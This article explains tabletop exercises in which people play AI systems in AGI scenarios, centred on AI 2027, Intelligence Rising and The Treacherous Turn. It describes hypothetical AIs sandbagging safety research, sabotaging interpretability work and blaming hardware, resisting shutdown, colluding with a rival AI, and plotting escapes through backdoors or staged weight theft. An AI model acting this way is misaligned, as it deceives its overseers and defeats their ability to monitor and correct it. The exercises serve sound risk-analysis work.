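# People Playing AI Systems in AGI Scenario Tabletop Exercises

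## Tabletop exercises and the person who plays the AI

A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation in which people take roles and decide, turn by turn, how a scenario unfolds. Armed forces, emergency services and government departments use these exercises to rehearse crises that they cannot stage. Since the late 2010s, a few groups have used them to think through the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence. In some of these games, one or more participants play the AI systems, while others play laboratories, governments and the public. The best documented games of this kind developed around *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published in April 2025.

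A tabletop exercise needs only a room, a few hours, a starting situation and a set of roles with goals. It is played in turns, each representing some weeks or months. During a turn the players talk, bargain and threaten, then state what their characters do. Some actions are public, such as a president banning the export of computer chips. Other actions are private, and players describe them only to the facilitator, who runs the exercise, plays the rest of the world and decides what happens when actions are contested. For example, the player for China might secretly order the theft of an AI model on the same turn that the player for an American company spends its money on security. The facilitator weighs one against the other, gives the theft perhaps a 40 percent chance of success, and rolls dice. After the last turn, the players step out of their roles and discuss what happened, often learning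 only then what the others did in secret.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes an afternoon tabletop exercise in which he played the AI. A dozen people sat around a conference table with a facilitator from the AI 2027 team. One played the US president, another played the chief of staff, and one man represented all AI safety researchers. Each 30-minute round covered a few months of the scenario.

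### What the players are gaming out

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do, though definitions vary. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, sets a high threshold, defining AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

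A takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does the research. An AI that helps researchers lets them build a better AI sooner, and the better AI helps them even more. The AI Futures Project measures this effect with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 10, a company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one month as it would in ten months without AI help. The group attributes half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, which does not speed up in the same way, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times faster.

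An AI is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers or humanity want. A misaligned AI may still be extremely good at its job. Developers train a model rather than program it line by line, so they cannot check its goals by inspecting it. They can write a model specification, which states how the AI should behave and whose instructions come first, and train the model to follow it. After that, they have to judge its goals mostly from its behavior, and a model that has adopted the rules may pass the same tests as one that has learned to act as if it had.

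### The AI 2027 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote the content of AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. The team drew on about 25 of its own tabletop exercises, and later games used the published story as their starting point.

In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain focuses on building AIs that are good at AI research, so that each model speeds up work on the next. Agent-1 raises the multiplier to 1.5 in early 2026, and Agent-2 raises it to 3 in January 2027. In February, China steals Agent-2's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, and can now run it too. China's leading company, DeepCent, stays close enough behind that OpenBrain is afraid to pause. By March, Agent-3 codes better than the best human engineers,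 and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. Agent-4 follows in September. Each copy is better at AI research than any human, 300,000 copies work at about 50 times human speed, and the multiplier reaches 50.

Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks but could reward honesty only where someone could check it. It wants to keep doing AI research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and it treats the specification as a nuisance. It sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, on the small part of safety research that might expose it, and it intends to build a successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain uses Agent-3 as a monitor, which finds that copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety tasks when random noise is added, as if the noise had disturbed an effort to fail. Probes of the model's internal workings also suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover more than its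 work requires. None of this is proof, and DeepCent is two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

The AI Futures Project wrote two endings. In the first, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which makes itself indispensable to the company, the government and the military, and makes a deal with China's own misaligned AI at the expense of the humans on both sides. The two countries then celebrate a treaty under which a jointly designed AI replaces both systems. The new AI has the goals of both its predecessors, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that links the copies of Agent-4, catches the isolated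 copies telling contradictory lies, shuts the system down and goes back to older models. It then builds a new line of models that reason in readable English. That line reaches superintelligence in April 2028 and does what its overseers ask. People survive and grow rich, though a very small group controls the AIs.

The hopeful branch depends on a good deal of luck, and the team does not recommend it as a plan. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk research, that the team tried for some time to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment in a pause of two or three months. It had trouble making the geopolitics of a longer pause look realistic.

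The team considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but never firmly predicted it. Their medians, the dates by which each forecaster gave AGI even odds, were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) shows that by January 2026 these had moved to the end of 2030 and the beginning of 2035, a change that drew many headlines. In April 2026 the group brought its AGI dates forward by about a year and a half. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The main evidence was an estimate from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical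 rate, mostly because of AI. They calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

The group's exercise opens in April 2027 of the scenario, with the coding AI just built and the weights already stolen. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* explains that the organisers don't place much trust in the scenario as a forecast beyond this point. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme moves, and events depend on what the parties choose to do.

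### Why the AI gets a player

The organiser of a tabletop exercise can write the AI's behaviour in advance, which is enough for some purposes. The American policy research organisation RAND runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security. They discuss an acute crisis, with a simulated National Security Advisor leading the discussion, and recommend a response. The AI is part of the situation they face, and nobody plays it. This works well for studying how officials would react to a development in AI, but less well for studying how an AI would react to the officials, because a written scenario contains no AI response to moves that its writer did not foresee.

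The AI role is the part of one or more AI systems in an exercise, and the AI player is the person who plays it. The AI player can have goals that nobody else except the facilitator knows. This puts the other players in roughly the same position as OpenBrain's staff in the scenario, who hear what the AI tells them, see some of what it does, and have to decide how far to trust it. A facilitator who spoke for the AI could not easily create this doubt, because players rely on the facilitator for the facts of the game and would tend to trust the AI's statements too. The facilitator would also be judging whether his own moves succeeded.

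Hidden goals are of little use, however, if everyone can guess them. A story has to settle on one set of goals, and Lifland recalled on AXRP that the team forced itself to name specific ones for its misaligned AI, while giving that particular outcome a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. A game can choose the goals at random. Adler began his by rolling dice for his character's values, and a better roll could have given him an AI that wanted what humans want. If the AI were hostile every time, the other players would always be right to distrust it and would have nothing to work out.

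A person playing the AI can make moves that nobody scripted. In both endings of AI 2027, AIs do some of the decisive bargaining. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart agree to support each other against the humans. In the slowdown ending, the Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its own government, and the American AI reports the whole conversation to the White House. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had to invent both bargains by deciding for every side themselves. In a tabletop exercise, an AI player has to put the offer to another person, who may haggle, turn it down or tell everyone. The AI player can also lie about a test result, claim that a task is impossible or refuse an order, and the players for the company and the government have to respond immediately.

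Military planners have long used people in this way. A red team plays the enemy so that planners face an opponent who wants their plan to fail. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on an Arctic wargame about NATO, says that human role-play is at times fairly effective, but that it is expensive, hard to scale and vulnerable to the biases of whichever analysts are available. The exercise it describes tested the reverse, whether an AI could simulate the adversary. The concern about bias also applies when a person plays an AI, because the person's choices will reflect what they believe AIs are like. A red team that plays a foreign government can at least study how that government has behaved, but nobody has yet observed a superintelligence pursuing a goal of its own.

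### Playing something smarter than oneself

The basic difficulty with the role is that a person cannot plan as a superintelligence would. The AI Futures Project compares the problem to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. Anyone who could do that reliably would be just as strong. Adler admitted that his plans in his own game were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's.

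The person playing the AI also has far less time to think than the AI would. In September 2027 of the scenario, a year passes every week inside the collective of Agent-4 copies. If a round represents three months, as it might have in Adler's game, each of the 300,000 copies would do about twelve years of work per round. The AI player has half an hour and spends much of it talking to the other players.

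It is also not obvious that one person can play "the AI." In AI 2027, individual copies of Agent-4 do not mind being shut down, which happens routinely during research, but the collective does, and it protects itself much as a company would. Researchers at the company that built it suspect that talk of an AI's "true goals" is a massive oversimplification. A player with a short statement of values and a single voice has to make the same simplification for the role to be playable.

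A facilitator can make up some of the gap between the player and the AI by ruling that the AI's hacking or research succeeds where a human's would fail, but the player still has to think of something to attempt. The AI Futures Project faced the same limit in its written scenario, so it had Agent-5 rise through ordinary lobbying and office politics, done extremely well. The team argues that the plot would hold even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. An AI player can also stick to schemes that a clever person could carry out, but this leaves out whatever only a superintelligence would have thought of, which limits what any such game can show about real systems.

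## Intelligence Rising and The Treacherous Turn, 2017 to 2023

Before the AI Futures Project built its exercise, other designers had made two games about advanced AI. In Intelligence Rising, the players run governments and technology companies, and nobody plays the AI they build. In The Treacherous Turn, the players control the AI together, and the person running the game plays everybody else.

### Intelligence Rising

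In July 2017 Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and tried out a role-play about the future of AI with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, who both worked there. According to CSER's web page *Intelligence Rising*, the session "did not end well". Avin kept developing the role-play with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, and for two years it had almost no rules.

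*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reviews more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. Players chose their own roles in governments, armies, companies, campaign groups or bodies such as the UN, and tried whatever their characters might do. The facilitator decided the outcomes, sometimes with a random number generator. Players were supposed to be realistic but not timid, so about one action in ten should be one they thought had only a 10 percent chance of happening. One game, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent, China about to found a small city on Mars, and reports that somebody had developed AGI. Sources in the game were between 25 and 75 percent confident that the system was safe.

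Avin and colleagues do not list AI systems among the roles. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), the designers learned from the free-form games that players with no advanced AI research of their own, and no power to govern anyone else's, had few moves and seldom changed the outcome. When the designers turned the exercise into a structured game at a five-day workshop in 2019, they kept four teams: the United States, China and two technology companies, usually Alphabet and Tencent.

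Each turn, a team chooses policy actions and allocates its researchers without knowing what the other teams have chosen, and the facilitator then works out all the results together. A team may attempt any policy action, from hacking a rival to passing a law or blockading Taiwan, but it gets only two per turn, so it has to leave most problems alone. The facilitator judges whether an action works using the team's scores for hard (military) power, soft power, cyber power and budget. A team can keep its research or its policy actions secret, although *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of briefing slides for players, requires at least one of the two policy actions to be public.

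The game uses dice to settle what the facilitator cannot. Under the rules in the slides, a five or six on a six-sided die counts as a success, so each die succeeds one time in three. In the 2019 version, a research project got one die for each unit of "talent" that a team assigned to it. If a project needs only one success, four dice raise its chances to about 80 percent, which helps explain why teams spent so much effort poaching each other's researchers.

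The research follows a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries unlock which others. A general language model, for instance, unlocks a text-completion product, which adds to the budget, and automated propaganda, which adds to soft power. The online version, which the team began testing in 2020, has one lane for language and models of the world and another for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The fourth and last level is "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can be either AGI, which the game defines as an agent pursuing goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a collection of specialised systems that together can do as much.

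A team wins by developing transformative AI safely, or by holding a three-point lead over everyone else in one of its four numbers for a full turn. Everybody loses if global stability falls to zero, or if anyone develops transformative AI with insufficient safety measures.

Teams can improve their odds of building a safe system by researching safety technologies on the tree. When a team deploys its system, the facilitator decides how safe it is, typically by rolling dice, and narrates the ending accordingly. Often more than one team deploys on the final turn. Each then rolls separately, and one unsafe system makes the ending bad for everyone. If each system had an 80 percent chance of being safe, two would both be safe 64 percent of the time, and three would all be safe only about half the time. The game represents an AI's alignment as a probability that humans can raise or lower. Even when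 the system is AGI, which by definition has goals, no player knows what those goals are or acts on them.

### The facilitators' study

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, that Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher facilitated between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 participants, though games at conferences had as many as 60. The games took place at AI companies, think tanks, universities and two insurance companies. At least 39 of them included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

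They observed that no team delayed the deployment of transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game. At least one team championed AI safety in almost every game, and the company teams spent much of their time persuading governments that it mattered. But the same companies usually put most of their researchers on capabilities, then hurried to develop the missing safety technologies as the end approached.

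Players sometimes held back while transformative AI was still a prospect, but not when a team had the system ready to deploy. Some paused development before anyone reached the top of the tree. The facilitators say that this often prevented a catastrophe, although they think such a pause may be less realistic. In a few games, players agreed on a treaty to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator could then secretly ask each party whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with substantial research resources was not.

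The rules explain some of this. Safe deployment is a way to win, and a team that reaches the top of the tree on the final turn has no later turn to wait for. A player who accepts an 80 percent chance of safety also risks only a bad end to a game. The designers made AI progress faster than they expected it to be, partly to keep the game's politics recognisable, and this left governments less time to react. They later found, to their chagrin, that the faster pace had been surprisingly accurate. These players' choices are still informative, because the players knew the arguments for caution better than most people do and had no real money or career at stake in going ahead. But the choices don't show how likely a real company would be to wait.

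The study has written records for only some of its 43 games. Facilitators were meant to fill in a form after each game, recounting its main events and ranking how prominent eleven themes had been, but they did so for only 17. They had also written reports to clients for about a quarter of the games. For the rest, the study depends on memory. Alexander Saeri, the one author who had not facilitated, gave each of the other three a digest of their own forms. The three separately listed their answers to three broad questions, then sorted the answers into clusters together. They could correctly remember a fact like "no team ever delayed" without notes, but claims that something happened "often" or "in quite a few games" are harder to trust, and the study seldom gives counts for them.

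Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote up what happened. The facilitators acknowledge that they pushed its stories in particular directions "both explicitly and implicitly". They regularly compared notes, so their recollections are not independent, and they varied in how they judged the safety of a finished system. This variation matters because that judgment and a roll of the dice determine the AI's behaviour in the game. The facilitators were also paid for some of the games with paying clients, though about half of the 43 games were unpaid.

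They also remarked that players from the United States and Europe were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, though it was not clear that the more confident portrayals were more accurate. Even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other. This matters for any game that asks someone to play an AI, because a player who cannot convincingly play a politician they have watched on television for years will not find a misaligned superintelligence any easier.

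The later game kept the same format, and still no one played the AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, from March 2025, describes four teams drawn from governments and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and games lasting four to five hours.

### The Treacherous Turn

Kokotajlo had proposed the opposite arrangement well before 2023. He imagined a game like *Dungeons & Dragons*, in which a small group of friends play characters while a game master describes the world and speaks for everyone else in it. The players would be a secretly misaligned AI, or a society of AIs on one server, trying to take over the world during a takeoff. The game master would play the company that built the AI, the company's scientists and the politicians in Washington.

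Much of the proposal is about how ordinary people could play something with superhuman abilities. To imitate an AI that thinks very fast, players could stop the clock at any time to argue about what to do, and a sufficiently fast AI might fit a year of research into one instant of the story. To imitate better judgment, players would earn tokens each time their AI improved itself and could use them to undo a move that had gone badly, as if the AI had foreseen the result and never made it. If copies of the AI lost contact with one another, the game master would move some players to another room. If human overseers could read the AI's thoughts, certain words would be forbidden at the table, and saying one would raise the alarm.

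The players would face an alignment problem of their own, because some ways of improving their AI would risk producing a successor with different goals. Kokotajlo hoped that enough people would play to end the belief that humans could always just pull the plug. He also hoped that watching machine-learning researchers and policy experts play would show how they expected events to go.

A team of designers took up the idea in a project that Kokotajlo mentored at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people starting out in AI safety research. *AI takeover tabletop RPG The Treacherous Turn*, his call for volunteers to test the game, describes a scenario in which a game-playing AI in a nursing home has noticed what looks like a much larger game outside and wants to reach the internet to play it. The game is named after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI that has behaved well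 while weak becomes strong enough to stop pretending.

The finished version of The Treacherous Turn came out in May 2023. In its starter scenario, *A Game Called Reality*, the AI must earn as many points as it can from expressions of human happiness. This is a simple case of misalignment, because smiles are easier to count than well-being and can be produced in harmful ways. The AI begins in a stage called "Confinement". The Treacherous Turn's *Downloads* lists its specialisations as physical, "agentic" and "epistemic" theory, but not digital theory, even though many of its obstacles are digital. The Treacherous Turn's *Web Tool* explains that each player typically controls one specialisation, so several people have to agree on what one AI will do. An online tool logs their schemes and tracks how the AI uses its computing power.

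Kokotajlo (2023) announced the game on 22 May in *The Treacherous Turn is finished! (AI-takeover-themed tabletop RPG)* and recommended it as a way to "red team" AI safety by thinking as a hypothetical misaligned AGI would. Groups could also write their own scenarios. Someone with a view about how AGI will arrive, which safety methods the companies will use and what the law will require could build that view into a scenario and let players look for flaws. Kokotajlo thought scenario-writing was a badly underrated way to forecast and plan.

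### What each design can reveal

Intelligence Rising is a game about what people do with a dangerous technology while they compete for it. Even without a scheming AI, it can show a company putting off safety work, a government attacking the country that is about to win, or a treaty partner cheating. In 43 games, the players carried on to deployment without any AI at the table flattering them, hiding test results or promising them victory. The game cannot show whether players would see through an AI that did those things, because they decide how much risk to run but never have to decide whether to believe their own system.

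In The Treacherous Turn, players have to work out how to escape, whom to deceive and what to do first. A group may well find a plan that nobody studying AI safety had considered, and such a plan can be worth knowing about. But the game is a poor test of whether the plan would work, because the game master imagines the humans who have to notice and resist it, judges the AI's moves, and wants the players to enjoy themselves. The designers mainly wanted the game to be fun, reasoning that a dull one would be no use. The starter scenario rewards players who take risks and try outlandish plans. That suits beginners, but their success is little evidence of how real staff, police or governments would respond. One reader of Kokotajlo's original proposal had warned that role-playing games tend to follow human-like storylines and whatever is fun more than what is likely, especially on a question as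 unclear as what an AGI could do.

There is some evidence that role-play can predict human decisions. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices were very bad at forecasting decisions in conflicts when they only imagined themselves in another person's position. Groups that role-played the conflicts were much more accurate. This favours Intelligence Rising, whose players stand in for other people. The researchers could check those forecasts against what the real parties had decided, but no such check exists for the plans of a misaligned superintelligence.

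Kokotajlo's early proposal included a second game that would have put the AI and its makers in the same match. It was a modification of *StarCraft*, a video game in which rival players build bases and armies. Anyone who built a supercomputer could summon an extra player from a higher skill level. An aligned newcomer would win if its summoner won, while an unaligned one would win only if everybody else lost. Only the newcomer would know which it was, and it was likely to be unaligned unless the summoner had first spent resources on alignment research centres. It would start with nothing but the supercomputer, so the summoner had to decide how many troops to hand over, and might keep tanks around the machine in case of betrayal. The newcomer would actually be better at the game than its summoner, which a role-player cannot achieve by acting. The AI Futures Project's exercise also puts both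 sides in the same game, and it kept the hidden goal but did not include a stronger player.

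## The AI Futures Project's exercise and its AI role, 2024 to April 2025

The exercise behind AI 2027 takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. The AI Futures Project runs it on request and lets other groups run it themselves. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists.

### Starting in April 2027

The exercise begins in April 2027 of the AI 2027 story. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. China has stolen model weights and is running its own copy, and AI is speeding up research on both sides.

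The organisers start there because they trust the story only up to about this point. They think that governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before somebody builds an automated research engineer, that no AGI company is likely to become secure enough to stop China soon, and that the race appears to be tightening. If they are right, players in a game that began in 2025 could change little in the first turns.

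A drawback of this starting point is that no player can prevent the theft. In the scenario, Chinese intelligence uses an insider's credentials to take the weights in under two hours, copying about 4 percent of the model from each of roughly 25 servers. A player who believes that better security in 2026 would have changed what followed cannot test that idea in the game.

The organisers' short description also leaves some doubt about which model China has. In the scenario, China stole Agent-2 in February, but the description reads as if it had stolen the successor, Agent-3, which is the superhuman coder. Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research and Agent-3 quadruples it, so China is not hopelessly behind with either model. But in mid-2026 it has only about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, much of it from older chips.

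According to the AI Futures Project, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. Research goes only four times faster, because it needs more than coding. Agent-3 is still weak at "research taste", the ability to tell which experiments are worth running, so OpenBrain keeps its human engineers to manage it. If the game follows the scenario on this point, the AI player starts as a character that codes better than any human but still depends on people for direction.

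### The roles

The organisers have not published a fixed list of roles. Accounts of individual games usually include the US president, China's leadership and the head of the leading American AI company. Other players have taken the White House chief of staff, rival AI companies, Europe, or NATO and the other US allies. One player usually represents everyone who works on AI safety, and the AI systems are also a role.

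These roles have very unequal power. In a November 2024 game, the player for NATO and the US allies kept joking that those countries had made themselves irrelevant. By contrast, several people want to talk to the AI player every turn, because the company needs the AI's work, the president needs the advantage it brings, and the safety player needs to find out what it wants.

Unlike in Intelligence Rising, the AI is in the game from the start, and its early actions can affect how much the humans trust it with later. One person may also play more than one system. At each of the two tables in November 2024, one participant played "the AIs", which could put that person on both sides of the race.

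### Dice for goals, turns for abilities

The AI player gets a set of abilities and a goal determined by rolling dice at the start. The goal can be quite short. Adler's AI, for instance, was not evil but would put its own preservation ahead of humanity if it had to choose.

The dice may produce a different Agent-3 from the one in the scenario. In April 2027 of the story, Agent-3 is misaligned but isn't plotting against anyone. It mostly does its job, but it cares more about producing work that looks good to OpenBrain than about work that is good. OpenBrain's safety team can't establish this, because an AI that was biding its time could produce the same test results. A day of Agent-3's work also takes humans several days to check. Players who have read the scenario are no better placed than the safety team to judge the Agent-3 in their game.

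A short goal leaves the AI player a lot to decide. An AI that wants to survive might care about its running copies, its stored weights or a successor that shares its values. The player's plan depends on which of these matters, since an AI that cares only about its running copies should resist an upgrade, while one that cares about its values might welcome it.

The AI becomes more capable every round, including at training stronger AIs. The pace comes from the scenario, in which AIs go during 2027 from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at every task. The team thinks progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster, but a game has to run at one speed. At a fifth of the speed, governments would have several years to notice and react, rather than a few turns.

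The AI player does not get smarter between rounds, so the AI's growing abilities have to come from the facilitator's rulings, which therefore matter more to the AI player than to anyone else at the table. A former diplomat playing the president can draw on experience of what presidents can get done, but the AI player has to ask the facilitator what a superhuman hacker could do.

The team has not released the AI player's briefing, the list of goals that the dice select from, the odds of each goal, the schedule on which abilities grow, or any guidance for facilitators on judging the AI's moves. Without the odds, an outsider can't tell whether the AI is hostile in one game out of five or four out of five. The team later advertised for a developer to build an online version in which language models could play the other characters. One interested designer asked where to find the rules, because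 the AI 2027 website had so little about them.

Groups that ask can get enough material to run the exercise themselves. Sentient Futures, an organisation that works for the welfare of all sentient beings, ran it once unchanged and then rewrote it. Nineteen leaders of the animal movement played the rewritten version in Warsaw in September 2025, in four rounds over three hours, and the organisers published the materials. The roles covered governments, AI companies, meat and alternative-protein companies, animal advocates, funders and the media, but the list includes no AI. Instead, the facilitators announced after the second round that American companies had built AGI. One of the main consequences in the game was that the companies no longer needed the vegan employees who had gone on strike over the use of AI in animal farming, and the US government ordered their dismissal. The players treated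 AGI as an economic and political shock, and the published account does not discuss the AGI's own goals.

### One turn, step by step

The example turn below follows the rules known from the published descriptions, but the timings within the round, the moves and the odds are invented.

The opening turn covers April to June 2027. Before play began, a dice roll determined that the AI wants influence above all and will follow instructions when doing so doesn't conflict with that goal. Only the AI player and the facilitator know this.

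The facilitator spends the first five minutes describing the situation, in which OpenBrain has its superhuman coder, China is running the stolen model, and the White House knows about the theft.

The players then talk for 15 minutes. The company player asks the AI player how soon a successor could be ready. The AI player answers, "Two turns, and I could take over the safety testing as well, since your staff can't keep up with me." The staff really can't keep up. The safety player objects and asks for a third of the company's computing power to test the AI independently, and the company player offers a tenth. Meanwhile, the president and the Chinese leader discuss Taiwan in the corridor.

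Everyone decides what to do in the next five minutes. The president publicly tightens chip export rules. China's player hands the facilitator a note ordering another theft. The AI player writes in a note, "Do excellent work on everything except the tool that would let them read my reasoning. On that, make slow progress and blame the hardware."

The facilitator now settles two contested actions by rolling a hundred-sided die for each. China has a 30 percent chance of stealing from OpenBrain, which has improved its security since the last theft. The safety team has a 20 percent chance of noticing the sabotage because it has a tenth of the computing power; a third would have raised the chance to 50 percent. The theft fails, and the safety team misses the sabotage. The facilitator tells the players that somebody tried to break into OpenBrain but doesn't mention the sabotage, then announces that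 it is now July and the AI has become better than nearly all human researchers.

The company player's small decision about computing power matters more than it seems. If the AI player repeats the sabotage for six turns, its chance of going undetected is about 26 percent when the chance of discovery is 20 percent per turn, but less than 2 percent when it is 50 percent. The facilitator picked both discovery chances in a few seconds, and another facilitator could easily have picked different ones.

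The dice roll that sets the AI's goals matters just as much, though the company player can't see the result. If the roll had given the AI human values, the AI player could have sincerely offered to do the safety testing in exactly the same words, and only the private note would have been different.

### A game at The Curve, November 2024

In November 2024, two groups played Kokotajlo's exercise at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, California, meant to bring together people who worry about AI and people who don't. In this version, a takeoff happened in 2026. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, played the AIs at one table, and a participant who disagreed with most people at the conference played them at the other.

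At Kulveit's table, the player for OpenAI tried to act as he thought its chief executive, Sam Altman, would. When the US government's AI effort became one combined project, Altman lost the fight to control it on a die roll, and the same player had to continue as Elon Musk.

The dice gave Kulveit's AIs the goal of "true morality". The OpenAI player considered this close to coherent extrapolated volition, an AI safety term for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. The game ended well, which he credited to the roll. He thought AIs in such a scenario were far more likely to start out misaligned, and expected that the game would then have ended badly. The humans agreed to a pause near the end, but it was too loose to work, and he assumed that misaligned AIs would have stopped a stricter one. The goal is also odd to act out, because a player has no special access to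 true morality and can only do what they believe is right.

The human players ended up depending on the dice even though they weren't reckless. The OpenAI player gave his alignment team more or less what it insisted on, and thought he was being generous to Altman by doing so. At one point the company tried to take its safety concerns to the president, but the woman playing Donald Trump was distracted by geopolitics and didn't respond.

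His main conclusion was that everybody would hand decisions over to the AIs. The AIs would need only to appear helpful and aligned, because each side would expect its rivals to delegate anyway and would lose if it held back. Only a collective agreement could prevent this. Of the lessons a player might draw from the exercise, this is probably the one least weakened by having a human play a superintelligence, because the AI player doesn't need a superhuman plan to gain power that people hand over voluntarily. The conclusion still depends on the other players behaving as real leaders would, but they were attendees at an AI conference playing a game about a race.

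He also noticed that the game's outcome depended on when the AIs became superhumanly persuasive. People who take AI seriously disagree about this ability, and some he met at The Curve thought humans were already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be. He found this absurd, since an AI could imitate the best human persuaders, read every signal, take as long as it liked over each reply and rehearse the conversation on simulated people. The person playing the AI can do none of these things, so when the AI tries to persuade a president, the facilitator has to decide how convincing it would have been. The facilitator is then taking a side in the disagreement, and the outcome of the game may depend on that decision.

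He had heard that people with national security backgrounds had once played a game that was hopeful in important ways, and he wanted to know whether that would happen again.

### How the games end, and how many there were

The organisers summarise the outcomes in one paragraph and give no frequencies. Most games end with superintelligence being developed. Cyberattacks happen in every game, somebody sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a full world war. Some governments fail to pay attention and cede power to the leading company. The AGI follows human intentions in some games and is misaligned in others.

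Some of these results come largely from the design. Dice determine the AI's starting goals, so the frequency of misalignment depends first on odds that the team set. Superintelligence is a likely ending because the coder already exists at the start and the scenario reaches superintelligence by the end of the same year. That is only three or four turns if each covers a few months, and a four-hour session has room for more. Cyberattacks are easy to order and deny, and the story opens soon after a very successful one.

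The wars are more informative, because players have to choose them. An invasion of Taiwan means that someone playing China's leadership decided an open attack was better than losing the race. But "sometimes" and "a few" could mean very different numbers, and the organisers don't say what led to the wars or whether the AI player helped start them.

They also give three different counts of the games. The acknowledgements for AI 2027 mention more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of different people, while the scenario's introduction mentions about 25. Both describe the games that fed into the scenario, up to April 2025. The figure of 25 is more precise and fits better with "hundreds" of people, since at 8 to 14 players each, 25 games have between 200 and 350 seats, while a dozen have at most 168. An undated description of the exercise gives a count of over 30 for all runs so far. The simplest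 explanation for the higher count is that the team kept running games after the scenario came out.

### What the games gave to AI 2027

The AI Futures Project credits the games with forcing it to be concrete. Someone in an ordinary discussion can say that a superintelligence would find a way to win and not explain how, but a person playing the AI will be asked what it actually does, and the other players will try to stop it. The project says that running the exercises and researching the scenario gave it a much better sense of the strategic landscape.

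The AI Futures Project has not said which events in its scenario came from which games, so readers can't tell whether, for example, a player first thought of the secret deal between the American and Chinese AIs. The games were one influence among several. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped that version and started over, exploring many other branches along the way. More than 100 people also gave feedback.

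An exchange about the slowdown ending shows that the games also had gaps. In that ending, humans catch Agent-4, cut its shared memory and shut it down. After publication, a reader asked why Agent-4 had let this happen. It ran the company's cybersecurity and could probably see that the humans suspected it. It could have planted a backdoor to escape after a shutdown, let a competitor steal its weights while making the theft look like an ordinary failure, or leaked damaging information about the people trying to stop it.

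A member of the team called this the best objection so far. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but much weaker at office politics, that the committee might have decided out of its sight, and that an early escape attempt would have been very risky. He also said that none of the reader's proposed moves had come up in the team's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. Since the players in about 25 games, many of them well informed, missed moves that one reader thought of after reading the story, a move's absence from the games is weak evidence that a real AI wouldn't make it.

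### What an AI might come to want

The team also tried to work out which goals an advanced AI was likely to have. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) lists six possibilities for an AI like Agent-3, argues for and against each, and ends with the team's odds. He doesn't mention the exercise or connect the list to the dice. In an earlier version, *What goals will AIs have?*, the team asked forum readers what it had missed.

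The hopeful possibility is that the AI adopts the goals its developers wrote down in a model specification or in a system prompt, the standing instructions an AI's operator gives it. The text plays a large part in training, but the graders who apply it make mistakes, and an AI that only appears honest may score as well as one that is honest. Alternatively, the AI might adopt the goals its developers intended where these differ from what they wrote. A smart AI could probably tell the difference, but hundreds of employees don't share a single intention, and their hopes affect training less directly than the text does.

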